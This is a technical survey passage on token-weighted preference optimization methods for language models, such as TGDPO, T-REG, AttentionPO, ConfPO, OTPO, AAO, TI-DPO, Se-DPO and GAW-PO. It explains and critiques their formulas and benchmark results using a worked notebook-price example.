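There is some direct evidence that the weights are informative. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which words made a response harmless, and those words ranked on average at the 88th percentile of the DPO-based weights, compared with the 69th for the prompt-based ones. But safety may be an easy case, because words like "illegal" and "unethical" often reveal whether a response is harmless. The weights also rise toward the end of long responses, whether chosen or rejected, and this rise appears to be an artifact of the contrasting models.

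Liu and colleagues also found that the chosen reward rose during training on summaries, while under DPO it fell. However, they measured the weighted reward, which can rise because of a few heavily weighted tokens while the probability of the complete response falls, so the result doesn't show that their method avoids likelihood displacement.

### Using an earlier run to set β

If the contrasting models come from DPO, a simpler option is to compare one DPO model with the reference model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, do this by training a model with DPO, computing its implicit reward for every token in the dataset, and then training a new policy from the original starting point. If $\hat r$ is the earlier model's token reward, the weights are

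$$\omega_{w,t} = 1 + \alpha\, \hat r_{w,t}, \qquad \omega_{l,t} = 1 - \alpha\, \hat r_{l,t}$$

Multiplying β by these weights gives each token its own β. A token that the earlier run favored counts more in a chosen response and less in a rejected one. The setting α must be small enough to keep the weights positive.

The derivation divides the unknown token reward by the weight before solving for the best policy, so the weight may depend on the token itself. This avoids one of the problems in TIS-DPO's derivation, but it leaves a partition function at every prefix. The preference probability becomes $\sigma(\varphi + \delta)$, where $\varphi$ is the weighted margin and $\delta$ collects the partition functions, which nobody can compute. TDPO replaced these terms with KL divergences. Zhu and colleagues drop them because $\delta$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained and the logistic function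 $\sigma$ is increasing, so any change to the policy that raises $\sigma(\varphi)$ also raises $\sigma(\varphi + \delta)$.

This is true for a single pair, but training averages over many pairs, and $\delta$ affects how much each one contributes to the gradient. If a pair has $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, its gradient factor should be proportional to $\sigma(-2.5)$, or 0.08. Without $\delta$ it is proportional to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38, so the pair gets nearly five times too much weight relative to a pair whose $\delta$ is zero. When pairs conflict, as they do in any real dataset, dropping $\delta$ also changes the best policy, so it is an approximation.

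For example, Zhu and colleagues use the same theorem to present SimPO as a special case of their framework, arguing that its constant γ doesn't change where the maximum lies. Yet in Meng and colleagues' tests, setting γ to zero lowered the win rate.

TGDPO nonetheless beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with every model tested. Each model wrote its own responses, and a reward model, PairRM or ArmoRM, picked the best and worst:

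| Starting model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: TGDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 41.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 42.5% | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 35.8% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 43.0% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are raw win rates, with no correction for length.

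The token rewards can also come from SimPO. Starting from a Llama 3 8B model with only supervised fine-tuning, TGDPO reached 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with rewards from DPO and 26.9% with rewards from SimPO, while SimPO reached 16.4%. The two TGDPO runs also used different values of β, 0.1 with DPO's rewards and 0.01 with SimPO's, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap between them.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that TGDPO is easier to train. When they ran each method on the Llama 3 8B PairRM data until its loss stopped falling, DPO dropped to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO to 4.6%, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%.

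The published formula and settings don't explain TGDPO's nine-point gain over DPO, because they give weights very close to 1. For Llama 3 8B with PairRM, the earlier run used β = 0.01, and α was 0.5, so a chosen token that became ten times as probable in that run would have a weight of only 1.012. TGDPO should therefore behave almost exactly like DPO at the same β of 0.1, which scored 34.8%. Taking the token rewards from that weaker DPO model instead made little difference to TGDPO, which still scored 42.8%. Zhu and colleagues see this as robustness, but it could also mean that the token rewards matter less than some other detail of the training.

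### Asking for a better and a worse rewrite

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get token rewards without training a second model. They show the reference model a question and an answer, and ask it to rewrite the answer to be more helpful, correct, coherent and concise. A second prompt asks for the opposite. The model doesn't actually write anything. Instead, one pass with each prompt gives the probability of every token of the original answer as if it were the rewrite. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for a token's two probabilities, its reward is

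$$\hat r = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p^+}{p^-}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-} - 0.5$$

A token's reward lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the token "18" has a probability of 20% in a better rewrite and 60% in a worse one, its reward is −0.25.

Such rewards are noisy, and their sum may contradict the preference label. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary DPO loss and use the token rewards only in an added regularizer:

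$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\beta\, \sigma(-u) \sum_t \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers the tokens of both responses, and training treats $\sigma(-u)$ in the added term as a constant. The regularizer makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, regardless of which response they appear in.

Despite its different form, this is almost the same method as TGDPO. Adding the two gradients gives, for one pair,

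$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\sum_t (1 + \alpha\, \hat r_{w,t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t (1 - \alpha\, \hat r_{l,t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factors in parentheses are TGDPO's weights, and the two updates differ only in that T-REG computes the margin $u$ without them. Zhou and colleagues tried values of α up to 0.5, which keeps the weights between 0.75 and 1.25, so a correct token in a rejected response still loses probability even if it has the highest possible reward.

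The gains over DPO were larger for Llama 3 8B Instruct than for Gemma 2 9B. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard:

| Training | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% | 68.9% | 58.6% |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8% | 40.3% | 70.3% | 60.2% |
| SimPO | 52.5% | 33.1% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
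| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8% | 34.4% | 74.5% | 64.2% |

Further tests on Llama 3 suggest which parts of the method matter. Taking the token rewards from a DPO model instead of the prompts gave 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.9% on Arena-Hard, so the prompt-based rewards, which take less compute, were at least as good. Removing $\sigma(-u)$ from the regularizer gave 48.0% and 35.1%. Without this factor, the regularizer keeps its full strength while DPO's gradient fades, and the update no longer matches that of a weighted loss. Adding a likelihood term on every token of the chosen response, which helped Pang and colleagues in mathematics, lowered both scores below DPO's.

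Zhou and colleagues' evidence that T-REG improves credit assignment consists of three examples. In one, a response ignored an instruction about capital letters, and the offending word had a positive implicit reward after DPO but a negative one after T-REG. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of the token rewards and say they know of no benchmark for this.

### Weights from a judge's attention

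Huang and colleagues also use the reference model, but as a judge. They give it both responses and ask which is better, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The weights come from the model's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each position, an attention head assigns each token so far a share, and these shares, which add up to 1, determine how much information the head takes from each token.

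Their method, AttentionPO, computes the weights as follows:

1. Run the judge on the pair, and again with the order of the responses swapped.
2. In the last layer, record how much attention the verdict token pays to each token of the two responses, averaged over the heads and over both runs.
3. Rescale the values so that they add up to 1 within each response.
4. Give the first token an average weight and rescale the rest. Language models tend to pay a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink.
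5. Multiply by the length of the response, so that the average weight is 1 as in DPO.

This takes only two extra passes per pair, but the weights are far more uneven than those of the other methods:

| Method | Typical or possible weights |
|---|---|
| TGDPO (Llama 3 8B, PairRM) | 1.01 for a chosen token that became ten times as probable |
| T-REG | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| TIS-DPO | 0.61 to 4.48 if chosen, 0.22 to 1.65 if rejected |
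| AttentionPO | Up to about 33 in an average response |

The figure for AttentionPO follows from its training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the highest-weighted token has on average 9% of the weight in a chosen response of about 357 tokens.

The token-weighted objective has no exact solution, so Huang and colleagues derive an approximate one and bound its distance from the true optimum. The bound shrinks to zero as the weights become equal. But with a top weight of 33 and responses of 357 tokens, it is about 21, even if no token's log-ratio exceeds 0.01. The distance can never be more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for weights this uneven.

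The results were mixed. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model that had only supervised fine-tuning, called Base below, and the Instruct version. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9% | 32.3% | 21.6% |
| Base, MT-Bench | 6.54 | 6.13 | 6.52 |
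| Base, Arena-Hard | 38.5% | 47.0% | 49.7% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 49.0% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Instruct, MT-Bench | 6.73 | 6.51 | 7.19 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 54.9% | 52.1% |

With one model, AttentionPO beat DPO by more than 11 points on Arena-Hard but did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2. With the other model, it beat DPO by more than 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 but did slightly worse on Arena-Hard. It had the best average rank across the benchmarks of the methods tested.

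### What attention reveals about reasons

Huang and colleagues don't assume that a judge model's attention explains its judgments, and they review the long dispute about whether it does. Early studies found attention heads that track linguistic relations, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. Later studies showed that attention can change without changing the model's prediction. Others replied that attention is still useful evidence, though incomplete.

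Attention weights also call for caution because they measure how much information a head takes from a position, but not whether that information counted for or against the response. By the last layer, the representation at a position also contains information about the text before it, so strong attention to a full stop may reflect the sentence it ends.

For the model with only supervised fine-tuning, the tokens with the highest average weights are mostly words such as "True", "No", "Neutral" and "Positive", in both chosen and rejected responses. These words are often the whole answer to a classification question, so their weights may be high because they matter to the judgment. But the judge model is about to output a short verdict, and its attention may simply favor other words that look like verdicts.

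Two further experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains don't depend on finding the judge's reasons. They tried attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers. Earlier research had found that rollout agrees better than raw attention with other measures of a token's importance, but it lowered the Instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 60.8% to 54.8%. They also took the weights from other layers, and the first layer worked better than the middle ones. The model hasn't yet combined the tokens at the first layer, so attention there depends only on individual tokens and their positions and can't reflect a comparison of the two responses.

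Another option is to ask the judge directly. Huang and colleagues had the model divide each response into parts and score their importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the response accurately, so only about 10,000 of 60,000 pairs were usable. Training on these for up to five epochs still gave 58.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.4% on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard score was nine points higher than with attention. Stated importance may therefore be the better signal, at least for difficult prompts, if models can learn to report it reliably.

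### Giving DPO's token rewards to PPO

All these methods change DPO's loss, but *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO to improve reinforcement learning. Common implementations of PPO give the reward model's score only to the last token, and earlier tokens receive just the KL penalty. The paper's method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO. It then uses PPO to train the policy on its own samples, giving each token the DPO model's implicit reward.

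A token reward can be positive or negative, unlike a positive weight. A good intermediate step can still earn a positive reward when the policy's response ends badly. RTO also scores new text, whereas the weighted losses only reweight a fixed dataset.

Zhong and colleagues prove that an idealized version of RTO, which estimates token rewards by maximum likelihood, finds a near-optimal policy sample-efficiently, meaning without an impractical amount of preference data. This is possible even though preferences leave token rewards undetermined, because any two sets of token rewards that fit the preferences equally well differ only by reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The guarantee doesn't show that the credit for individual tokens is right. It is also for the idealized version, whereas the practical version replaces the maximum-likelihood estimate with the rewards from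 a DPO model.

With those rewards, it isn't obvious why PPO should find anything new. Suppose the KL penalty has the same β as the DPO run. PPO's objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big)$$

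This objective is highest when the policy equals the DPO model, so perfect optimization would only reproduce the model that supplied the rewards. A weaker penalty moves the policy further in the same direction. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and DPO has moved them to 80% and 20%, halving the penalty moves the optimum to 94% and 6%. Any improvement over the DPO model must therefore come from changing the penalty, adding another reward or optimizing imperfectly. Token rewards can still make training faster than ordinary PPO, because they provide earlier feedback on which choices helped.

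Zhong and colleagues' results are consistent with that second advantage. RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO leveled off early.

Other researchers found less consistent benefits. When Zhou and colleagues reran RTO, it beat DPO on Arena-Hard with both of their models, by 1.7 and 4.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2, it was 2.2 points ahead with Llama 3 but 1.3 behind with Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues got mixed results with DPO's token rewards in mathematics, which also suggests that the quality of the rewards limits this approach.

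Online training can also use the reward model to assign credit to tokens. Attention-Based Credit, a 2024 method that inspired AttentionPO, divides the reward model's final score among the tokens according to the model's attention. Two more methods for token credit in online training, S2T-RLHF and DATC, appeared in 2026. DATC uses the reward model's gradients. The gradient with respect to a token's representation measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that representation, so it measures influence more directly than attention does. But replacing a word is a large change, and a gradient may predict the effect poorly.

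## Token weights computed from the model being trained

Several methods compute token weights from the policy or from the frozen model it started as. Weights from a judge or a second model require extra computation and are only as good as that model. The methods use different signals: the policy's confidence in a token, the token's similarity to the other response, its influence on the model's predictions, the size of its implicit reward, or the conflict between penalizing the token and learning the chosen response.

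None of these signals directly measures whether a token is responsible for the verdict, that is, whether changing it could change which response people prefer. In the rejected notebook answer "Six notebooks cost 24 dollars, so with the coupon she pays 18", replacing "18" with "19" would correct the answer, while replacing "Six" with "6" would make no difference.

### Tokens the policy finds unlikely

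Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, train only on tokens to which the policy gives a relatively low probability. Their method builds on SimPO, so the reward of a response is an average log-probability, but the average covers only the selected tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S = \{t : \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \tau\}$$

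The threshold τ is the average token probability in the response. Training already computes these probabilities, so selecting tokens adds essentially no computation. The selection kept about 40% of the tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

One argument for the method comes from surprisal theory in psycholinguistics, which holds that a predictable word adds little information. For example, if a tokenizer splits "22" into two digits, the first may be a real decision while the second is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues also found that a small share of tokens, mostly unlikely ones, have much larger gradients than the rest. But this correlation is almost automatic, since unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients whatever the labeler thought of them.

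Suppose the average token probability in the rejected notebook answer is 60%, and the policy gives "Six" 5%, "24" 95% and "18" 10%. ConfPO then drops "24", so the correct intermediate result is not penalized, and keeps "18". It also keeps "Six", which is unlikely only because an answer can begin in many ways. If the policy instead gave "18" a probability of 80%, ConfPO would drop it and leave the error unpenalized.

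Confidence is nonetheless a useful signal. Training only on high-confidence tokens brought no improvement on AlpacaEval 2, although the policy learned to separate the chosen and rejected responses on those tokens. Selecting the same share of tokens at random also did worse than using them all. These are length-controlled win rates for two models that had only supervised fine-tuning:

| Tokens used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
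|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Random selection | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Unlikely tokens (ConfPO) | 28.9% | 28.3% |

The random-selection control shows that training on fewer tokens isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't establish that the unlikely tokens determined the verdicts, because it also discards more than half of the tokens with large gradients.

Applying the same selection to DPO brought larger gains of 5.2 points for Mistral and 4.0 for Llama. Yoon and colleagues report no random control for this version. DPO sums log-ratios instead of averaging them, so dropping half the tokens also shrinks the difference in length between the two responses, which can matter a lot.

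### Tokens with a match in the other response

Two methods compare the tokens of the chosen response with those of the rejected one, but they weight close matches in opposite ways. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTPO, which gives matching tokens more weight.

It relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Here the "material" is weight, and a plan $\Gamma$ says how much of it links token $i$ of the chosen response to token $j$ of the rejected one. The margin becomes a sum over all such links:

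$$u = \beta \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\,(\ell_{w,i} - \ell_{l,j})$$

Adding up a token's links gives its weight in the general weighted loss. To find the plan, OTPO minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_{w,i} - h_{l,j} \rVert + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\, P(\Gamma)$$

where $h$ is a token's internal representation in the last layer. The first term makes links between dissimilar tokens expensive. The second spreads the weight over many links, and the penalty $P$ keeps each token's total near 1, its weight in DPO. A token with a close counterpart has cheap links and therefore ends up with more weight. Finally, OTPO rescales the plan so that the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter one.

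The rationale resembles majority voting. If two answers to a question about the capital of France both say "the capital is Paris" and differ in their remarks about museums and novelists, the shared part is probably what answers the question. However, a point on which both responses agree can't explain why one was preferred. In the notebook example, OTPO may well match "19" with "18", since both state the final price, and rightly give them high weights. It may also match the two occurrences of "24" and so increase the penalty on a correct number.

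The ablation suggests that the choice of tokens contributes little. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with several weightings and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% |
| Equal within each response, same total for both | 52.6% |
| Cosine similarity, same total for both | 53.3% |
| OTPO | 53.4% |
| Optimal transport, but each response's total equals its length | 48.5% |

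Giving both responses the same total weight accounts by itself for 4.5 of the 5.2 points that OTPO gains over DPO. If one response has 300 tokens and the other 200, each token of the longer one gets a weight of 0.67. Optimal transport without equal totals is barely better than DPO, so most of OTPO's improvement here comes from correcting for length.

In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) reduce the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. DPO raises the probability of such a token in one response and lowers it in the other, and they argue that these conflicting updates hold back training. Their analysis partly undermines this argument, because it shows that the two gradients nearly cancel when the contexts are similar. Gradients that cancel do no harm, and removing them changes almost nothing. The argument works better for "24" in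 the two notebook answers, where the contexts differ enough for the penalty to have an effect.

AAO compares input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the model has processed any context. A token's score $S$ is its highest cosine similarity to any token in the other response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two thresholds, $a > b$, then determine the weight:

$$\omega = \begin{cases} (1 - S)^2 & \text{if } S > a \\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a \\ 1 + S & \text{if } S < b \end{cases}$$

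With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, a token that appears in both responses has a weight of 0. A token with no resemblance to the other response has a weight of 1, while a token with a score of 0.29 has a weight of 1.29. The most distinctive tokens therefore count slightly less than moderately distinctive ones, although AAO is meant to emphasize distinctive tokens.

The published formulas can't be exactly what Li and colleagues ran. The formula for $S$ rescales each token's similarities by their own minimum and maximum, then takes the largest, which is always 1, so every weight would be zero. A small network sets the thresholds. One of its two training losses measures the cosine similarity between weighted embeddings. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its cosine similarity, so this loss doesn't depend on the weights. The other loss raises the log-probability of the chosen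 response. If that loss also updates the policy, AAO includes a likelihood term like the one Pang and colleagues added to DPO, and some of AAO's reported gains could come from that term.

Ignoring context also causes errors. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that AAO treats a wrong token as shared if the same token appears anywhere in the chosen response. If the rejected notebook answer forgot the coupon and ended with "she pays 24", AAO would give the wrong price a weight of zero, because the chosen answer contains "24" as an intermediate result. Even "18" could get a lower weight if its embedding is close to that of "19".

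OTPO and AAO both beat DPO in their developers' tests. These results can both be true because OTPO's representations include context and AAO's don't, so a match means something different in each. But the results give little reason to treat either high or low similarity as a measure of a token's responsibility.

### Tokens that influence the next prediction

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces TI-DPO, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each token. It takes the largest logit at the end of the response, computes that logit's gradient with respect to each token's input embedding, and sums the absolute values of the gradient's components. A token scores highly if a small change to its embedding would greatly change the logit.

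The largest logit belongs to the token that the model predicts is most likely to come next, and it isn't a reward or a measure of quality. At the end of a finished answer, the most likely next token is often the end-of-text marker, in which case the score measures how much each token affects the model's prediction that the answer is over. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so the score can't distinguish tokens that improved the response from tokens that made it worse.

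TI-DPO mixes these scores, scaled to add up to 1, with a bell curve over positions:

$$\omega_t = \lambda\, \frac{I_t}{\sum_i I_i} + (1 - \lambda)\, P_t, \qquad P_t \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t - \mu}{T/4}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $I_t$ is the gradient score, μ is the middle of the response and $T$ is its length. The curve is about seven times as high in the middle as at either end. Yang and colleagues justify this shape by citing research showing that language models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, but that research concerns how models use their input rather than where responses go wrong. The error in the notebook answer is in the last word, where the curve is lowest. Huang and colleagues criticize the method for relying on position instead of content.

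A second loss, the triplet loss, uses a third response that the policy generates during training. It penalizes the policy unless this response is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. The distance between two responses is the sum of the squared differences between their log-ratios at each position, so they can be close without sharing any words.

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced each part of the method on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. These are averages of their scores in six categories, from mathematics to reliability:

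| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Equal weights | 56.6 |
| No triplet loss | 58.3 |
| No position curve | 58.5 |
| Full method | 60.7 |

The weights seem to help, since the full method is four points ahead of equal weights. But removing the position curve eliminates about half of that lead, even though the curve doesn't depend on what a response contains.

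Yang and colleagues also prove that TI-DPO has a lower expected loss than DPO. They assume that only a few critical tokens affect the reward, that the rest add random noise, and that the noisy tokens have weights below 1. Since the weights in each response add up to 1, critical tokens have weights below 1 too, so the result doesn't depend on identifying the critical tokens correctly.

### The size and reliability of the implicit reward

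Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a pair would not change the token weights in ConfPO, OTPO, AAO or TI-DPO if the model stayed the same. At best, these weights can mark the tokens likely to determine which response is preferred. Se-DPO's weights are more closely tied to the preference because they use the size of each token's implicit reward, which the policy learns from the labels.

Its weighting rule comes from a small optimization problem. Suppose the measured reward $\hat r_t$ of each token is its true reward $r_t$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variance of the weighted sum $\sum_t \omega_t \hat r_t$ is then $\sum_t \omega_t^2 \sigma_t^2$. To prevent the trivial solution of setting every weight to zero, *Se-DPO* fixes the total $\sum_t \omega_t |r_t|$ at a constant $C$. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the quantity to minimize is

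$$\sum_t \omega_t^2 \sigma_t^2 - \lambda\left(\sum_t \omega_t |r_t| - C\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\omega_t$ to zero gives $2\omega_t\sigma_t^2 = \lambda|r_t|$, and so

$$\omega_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token should get a high weight if its reward is large in magnitude and reliable. For example, if "18" and "Six" both have a reward of −0.6, but the reward for "Six" has six times the noise variance, "18" should get six times the weight.

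The rule reduces noise but can distort the total reward. For example, if a response has two tokens with true rewards of +0.6 and −0.4 and equal noise, the true total is 0.2. With an average weight of 1, the rule gives the tokens weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and the weighted total is 0.4. The constraint preserves the sum of the rewards' absolute values, but a preference depends on their signed sum.

The link between these weights and the KL penalty is weaker still. *Se-DPO* starts from an RLHF objective in which each token has its own penalty strength $\beta_t$. Solving it gives the token reward

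$$r_t = \beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta_t \log Z_t$$

so a token's weight relative to ordinary DPO should be $\beta_t / \beta$. The published loss uses the inverse, $\beta / \beta_t$, which fits the intuition that important tokens should be freer to change but doesn't follow from the formula. Huang and colleagues kept the weight that does follow.

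The partition functions $Z_t$ are another problem because, as in TDPO's derivation, they don't cancel between the two responses. *Se-DPO* acknowledges this in a footnote and describes the loss as a principled approximation. It adds that the average weight in each response is always 1, so training can't enlarge the leftover term by scaling up all the weights together.

The true rewards and their noise are unknown in practice, so Se-DPO substitutes the size of the policy's current implicit reward for $|r_t|$ and the reference model's entropy for $\sigma_t^2$. Entropy is high where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens. In a test run, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much each token's implicit reward varied between checkpoints in the second half of training. Dividing by entropy would give enormous weights to very predictable tokens, so Se-DPO uses a 65-parameter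 network that learns to combine the two signals, trained alongside the policy on the same loss. Se-DPO takes about 7% more time than DPO.

This setup has two risks. First, tokens whose probabilities have already moved away from the reference model's get larger weights, which makes them move further, so chance changes early in training can grow. Second, because the network is trained on the preference loss, it can reduce that loss by emphasizing tokens that already agree with the label, as SparsePO's masks can. The second risk is smaller here because the network's only inputs are the size of a reward and the entropy, not the token or the reward's sign.

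### Do the important tokens change during training?

*Se-DPO* mainly argues that token weights must change as the model learns. In a DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, only 56% of the tokens in the top 20% by implicit reward early in training were still in the top 20% at the end. For tokens ranked by the weights that Se-DPO learned in a separate run, the figure was 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

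*Se-DPO* reports that the rank correlation between the token weights at each checkpoint and the final weights rose from 0.49 to 1 over the run, and presents this as gradual stabilization. The final value of 1 isn't evidence of stabilization, because it compares the last checkpoint with itself. The tokens that decided a training pair's label stay the same throughout the run, because the pair's text and label never change. The weights change because the model's estimate of those tokens changes, as does the set of tokens it can still learn from.

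The more direct test is an ablation in which Se-DPO computes the weights once, after a short warm-up, and then freezes them. These are raw win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with two different reward models labeling the pairs:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| Frozen weights | 42.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% | 38.3% |
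| Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 50.6% | 43.3% |

Updating the weights made a large difference. Se-DPO's answers were longer than DPO's, but with ArmoRM labels it still led by nine points after AlpacaEval's length correction. However, the warm-up covers only about 4% of training, when the implicit rewards have barely moved from zero. The ablation therefore shows that weights from this early stage are poor, but leaves open whether weights frozen from a finished run would be poor too.

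The length of the warm-up had a large effect. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Se-DPO scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard with the default warm-up, 22.1% with none and 22.8% with a 20% warm-up, both slightly below DPO's 23.2%. If the benefit came from following changes throughout training, a 20% warm-up should have preserved most of it.

The 8-billion-parameter model also scored lower on MT-Bench when trained with Se-DPO than with DPO. It scored 6.9 instead of 8.2 with ArmoRM labels, and 7.4 instead of 8.0 with PairRM labels. The Se-DPO model trained with PairRM labels was weakest in mathematics, reasoning and coding, where a single wrong token can make the whole answer wrong.

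### Penalties that would harm the chosen response

GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, adjusts only the weights of rejected tokens. Its signal is the effect that penalizing a token would have on the chosen response. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability, which points in the direction that makes the token more likely. Penalizing the token moves the parameters the opposite way. If $g^+$ is the corresponding gradient for the chosen response, a small step of size η against $g_t$ changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

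$$-\eta\, \langle g_t, g^+ \rangle$$

A positive inner product means that the penalty would also make the chosen response less likely, which is how likelihood displacement arises. GAW-PO therefore reduces the penalty on tokens with high inner products. It compares each token with the chosen response of the same pair and with the average over all chosen responses in the dataset, and uses the larger value:

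$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g^+_{\mathrm{pair}} \rangle,\; \langle g_t, g^+_{\mathrm{data}} \rangle\big), \qquad \omega_{l,t} = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_i |s_i|}\right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every rejected token's weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. GAW-PO therefore redistributes the penalty among the rejected tokens and also roughly halves the total.

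GAW-PO computes the chosen gradient as a weighted sum over tokens, dividing each token's gradient by $2(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, because low-probability tokens would dominate an unweighted sum. This multiplies the gradient of a token with probability 99% by 50 and that of a token with probability 20% by about 0.6. ConfPO discards the predictable tokens that GAW-PO scales up. The two choices are compatible because ConfPO selects tokens to train on, while GAW-PO identifies behavior to protect.

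A separate gradient for every token over seven billion parameters would take far too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues compute gradients over about 160 million parameters instead. They split each weight matrix into a main part, made of its 64 largest singular components, and a remainder, and consider only changes to the main part. They use these parameters only to measure gradients, and the training that follows updates the full model.

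They also avoid storing the token gradients, since they need only the inner products. One pass of forward-mode differentiation, which computes how every output changes when the parameters move in a given direction, gives these products for every token in a response. Computing the weights still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but many runs can use the same weights.

### GAW-PO on a partly wrong answer

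In the notebook example, the chosen answer makes "24" more likely after "6 × 4 =". If the network computes the product in a similar way in both phrasings, the gradient for "24" in the rejected answer points in a similar direction. The rejected "18" competes for probability with the chosen "19", so its inner product is likely to be negative. With made-up scores, β = 0.1 and both models still identical, the downward push on each token would be:

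| Rejected token | Score $s_t$ | Weight | Push under DPO | Push under GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | +8 | 0.27 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| "coupon" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| "18" | −4 | 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.031 |

The wrong price now affects the training update more than twice as much as the correct product does. The correct product still has some effect because no weight falls below 0.27.

Real examples show a similar pattern. In a rejected answer that classified chemical oxides, the word "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. AAO can't make this distinction because its embeddings don't depend on context. Another rejected answer listed a gene and a laboratory technique as a drug combination. The token that began this false entry and the one that labeled it had high weights, while the tokens that completed the two names had low weights.

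A token can conflict with the chosen response without being wrong. Suppose the rejected response had the right price but was rejected for rambling, and it wrote "nineteen" where the chosen response wrote "19". "Nineteen" competes with "19" just as "18" does, as in Razin and colleagues' analysis of implicit rewards, so GAW-PO could give a correct word one of the highest weights in the response. GAW-PO's weights measure interference, which helps limit unintended side effects of training, but they don't show why the labeler preferred one response.

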